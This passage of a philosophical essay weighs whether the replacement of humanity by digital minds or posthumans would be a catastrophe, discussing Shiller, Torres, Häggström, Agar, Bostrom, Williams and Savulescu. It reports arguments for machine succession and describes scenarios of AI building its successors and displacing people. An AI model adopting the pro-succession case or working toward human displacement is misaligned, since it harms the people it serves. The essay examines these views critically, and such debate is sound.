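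Torres also claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital posthumans, and that an attempt might therefore lead to war. Opinion seems less lopsided, at least in America, where 59 percent of respondents to the Blue Rose poll rejected life under superintelligent AI. That is still a majority, and Shiller, who rules out forcing replacement on anyone, would have to wait for many people to change their minds.

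In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2026) called for an emergency stop after the evaluation group METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Häggström fears that AI will soon be able to build the next generation of AI without human help. If that happened quickly, machines could displace people before anyone had decided whether they should. Even a committed successionist has reason to worry, because rushed developers are less likely to produce the kind, happy beings that Shiller describes.

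In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything people can now achieve. He defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of living are properly valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. On this view, humans can have good reason to refuse a posthuman life without showing that posthumans are worse off.

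Suppose a woman has spent thirty years learning to play the cello with three friends. A posthuman could master the instrument in a second and might find the quartet's Thursday evenings unbearably slow. Agar would say this makes those evenings no less valuable for her. If she became posthuman, she would give up a real good, and the promise that she would no longer want it shouldn't reassure her.

Agar's view fits how people value their own families and languages, but it also gives posthumans equally good reasons to prefer their own lives. It can explain why humans shouldn't volunteer for replacement, but it can't show that a world of flourishing posthumans would be worse than ours. It also gives less guidance about small enhancements, since a child with a slightly better memory could still love the quartet.

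### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an outcome that would trouble nearly everyone in this dispute. He imagines an economy of digital minds under fierce competition. Running a whole mind means paying for parts that a given task doesn't need, so firms save money by sending each task to a specialised module, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for negotiation. Firms that keep whole minds go out of business. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules, and possibly neither the modules nor any combination of them would be conscious.

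Bostrom compares a civilisation without conscious beings to "a Disneyland without children". It could fill the galaxy with machines far more intricate than anything on Earth, but nobody would be there to experience them.

Critics of succession would regard this as a catastrophe because the people are gone. It is also a clear case of what Torres calls normative extinction. Shiller would have to agree that it is a catastrophe, because his argument depends entirely on the successors having good lives. The exceptions are people who value intelligence or complexity for its own sake, and perhaps the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm and that things will be as they should be when there are no people left.

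It could be very hard to tell this outcome from the one Shiller wants. He suggests that if machines act like us because of similar processes, we should think they have similar experiences, but he also calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know. If conscious successors would have lives three times as good as ours, and unconscious ones would have lives worth nothing, a simple expected value calculation would favour replacement once the chance of consciousness rose above one in three. At 40 percent, we would be accepting a 60 percent risk of a galaxy without conscious beings.

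Shiller's own premises support waiting before we replace humanity with artificial beings. He hopes for a utopia that might last for ever, and two hundred years spent studying consciousness first would be a very short delay by comparison. Human extinction can't be reversed if the artificial beings turn out not to be conscious.

### Does siding with humans need a justification?

Sutton, in appealing to the "point of view of the universe", and Shiller, in warning about bias in favour of our species, both assume that loyalty to humans must be justified from a standpoint outside humanity. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied this in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the cosmos, but he thought nothing else has any either, because the cosmos has no point of view from which anything could matter. Humans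 do matter to humans, and he didn't think this was an error that philosophy should correct.

Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thought the comparison failed. When a racist gives someone's race as a reason for treating them badly, other people can ask why race should count, and he has to fall back on claims about intelligence or character that turn out to be false. But a man who pulls a stranger out of a river can give "She's a human being" as his whole reason, and hardly anybody would ask for more.

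Williams tested this by imagining visitors from space who were wise, fair-minded and benevolent, knew far more about us than we did, and concluded that it would be better to remove us. Some humans might be persuaded and want to help. Williams thought the right question for these people would be "Which side are you on?" He was also suspicious of anyone who claimed to weigh all the suffering in the world impartially. He suggested that if we really grasped how much suffering there was and acted on it, we would destroy the planet if we could.

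The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu replied in the collection *Human Enhancement* (2009), in a chapter on what we would owe to enhanced beings. He argued that a racist can also ask which side you are on, so loyalty to a group can't show by itself that outsiders matter less. In his view, a being's moral status depends on its mental life, so a posthuman who could think, suffer and plan would have claims on us whatever its ancestry. Shiller goes further. Savulescu had argued elsewhere that prospective parents should select the child with the best expected life, and Shiller sees no reason why that child has to be biological.

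Each of them seems right about a different question. Savulescu's reply shows that it would be wrong for humans to torture or enslave a conscious machine just because it wasn't human. But it doesn't follow that they must hand over the planet. A mother may feed her own children first without proving that they are better than the children next door, though she may not harm her neighbours. Similarly, people can refuse to step aside for machines without proving that humans are better.

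Williams's position is less helpful for a merger than for an invasion from another star, where everybody knows who is on which side. If half the people in a town have linked their minds and some of them are your sons, the question of who is on which side may have no good answer.

### Three verdicts

"Catastrophe" can mean that an event is bad for those who live through it, bad for humanity, or bad for the universe. The first sense concerns how the lives of the people involved go, including their fear and grief. The second concerns what happens to humans as a continuing group with its own projects. A language can fare badly in this sense even if its last speakers are happy and their children do well speaking Spanish. The third can mean how good the outcome is when everyone's interests count, including those of machines and posthumans if they have any. This doesn't require anything to be good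 or bad for the universe itself, which Williams would say is impossible.

The verdicts can differ, as a few cases show:

| What happens | Bad for those who live through it? | Bad for humanity? | Bad for the universe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grieve for ten years, then flourish alongside superhuman tools | Yes, for a time | Probably not | Probably not |
| Humans die out slowly in comfort, and happy machines succeed them | Perhaps not, if the machines console them | Yes | Not on Shiller's view |
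| Humans die out slowly in comfort, and the machines feel nothing | Perhaps not, if they believe the machines are happy | Yes | Yes, for almost everyone in the dispute |
| Everyone dreads a merger and loves it afterwards | The dread is bad, and the rest depends on whose standards count | Depends on whether the merged minds are human | Probably not |

Žižek's claim about experience is most relevant to the first verdict. If people experienced the arrival of superintelligence as the end of their world, that would be bad for them. It could be one of the worst things ever to happen, because so many people would be affected, but it might still be good for their descendants.

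The two slow extinctions are more worrying because we couldn't tell them apart by how people felt. In both, the last people on Earth could talk to kind and amusing machines every evening and die believing that the machines would take good care of the world.
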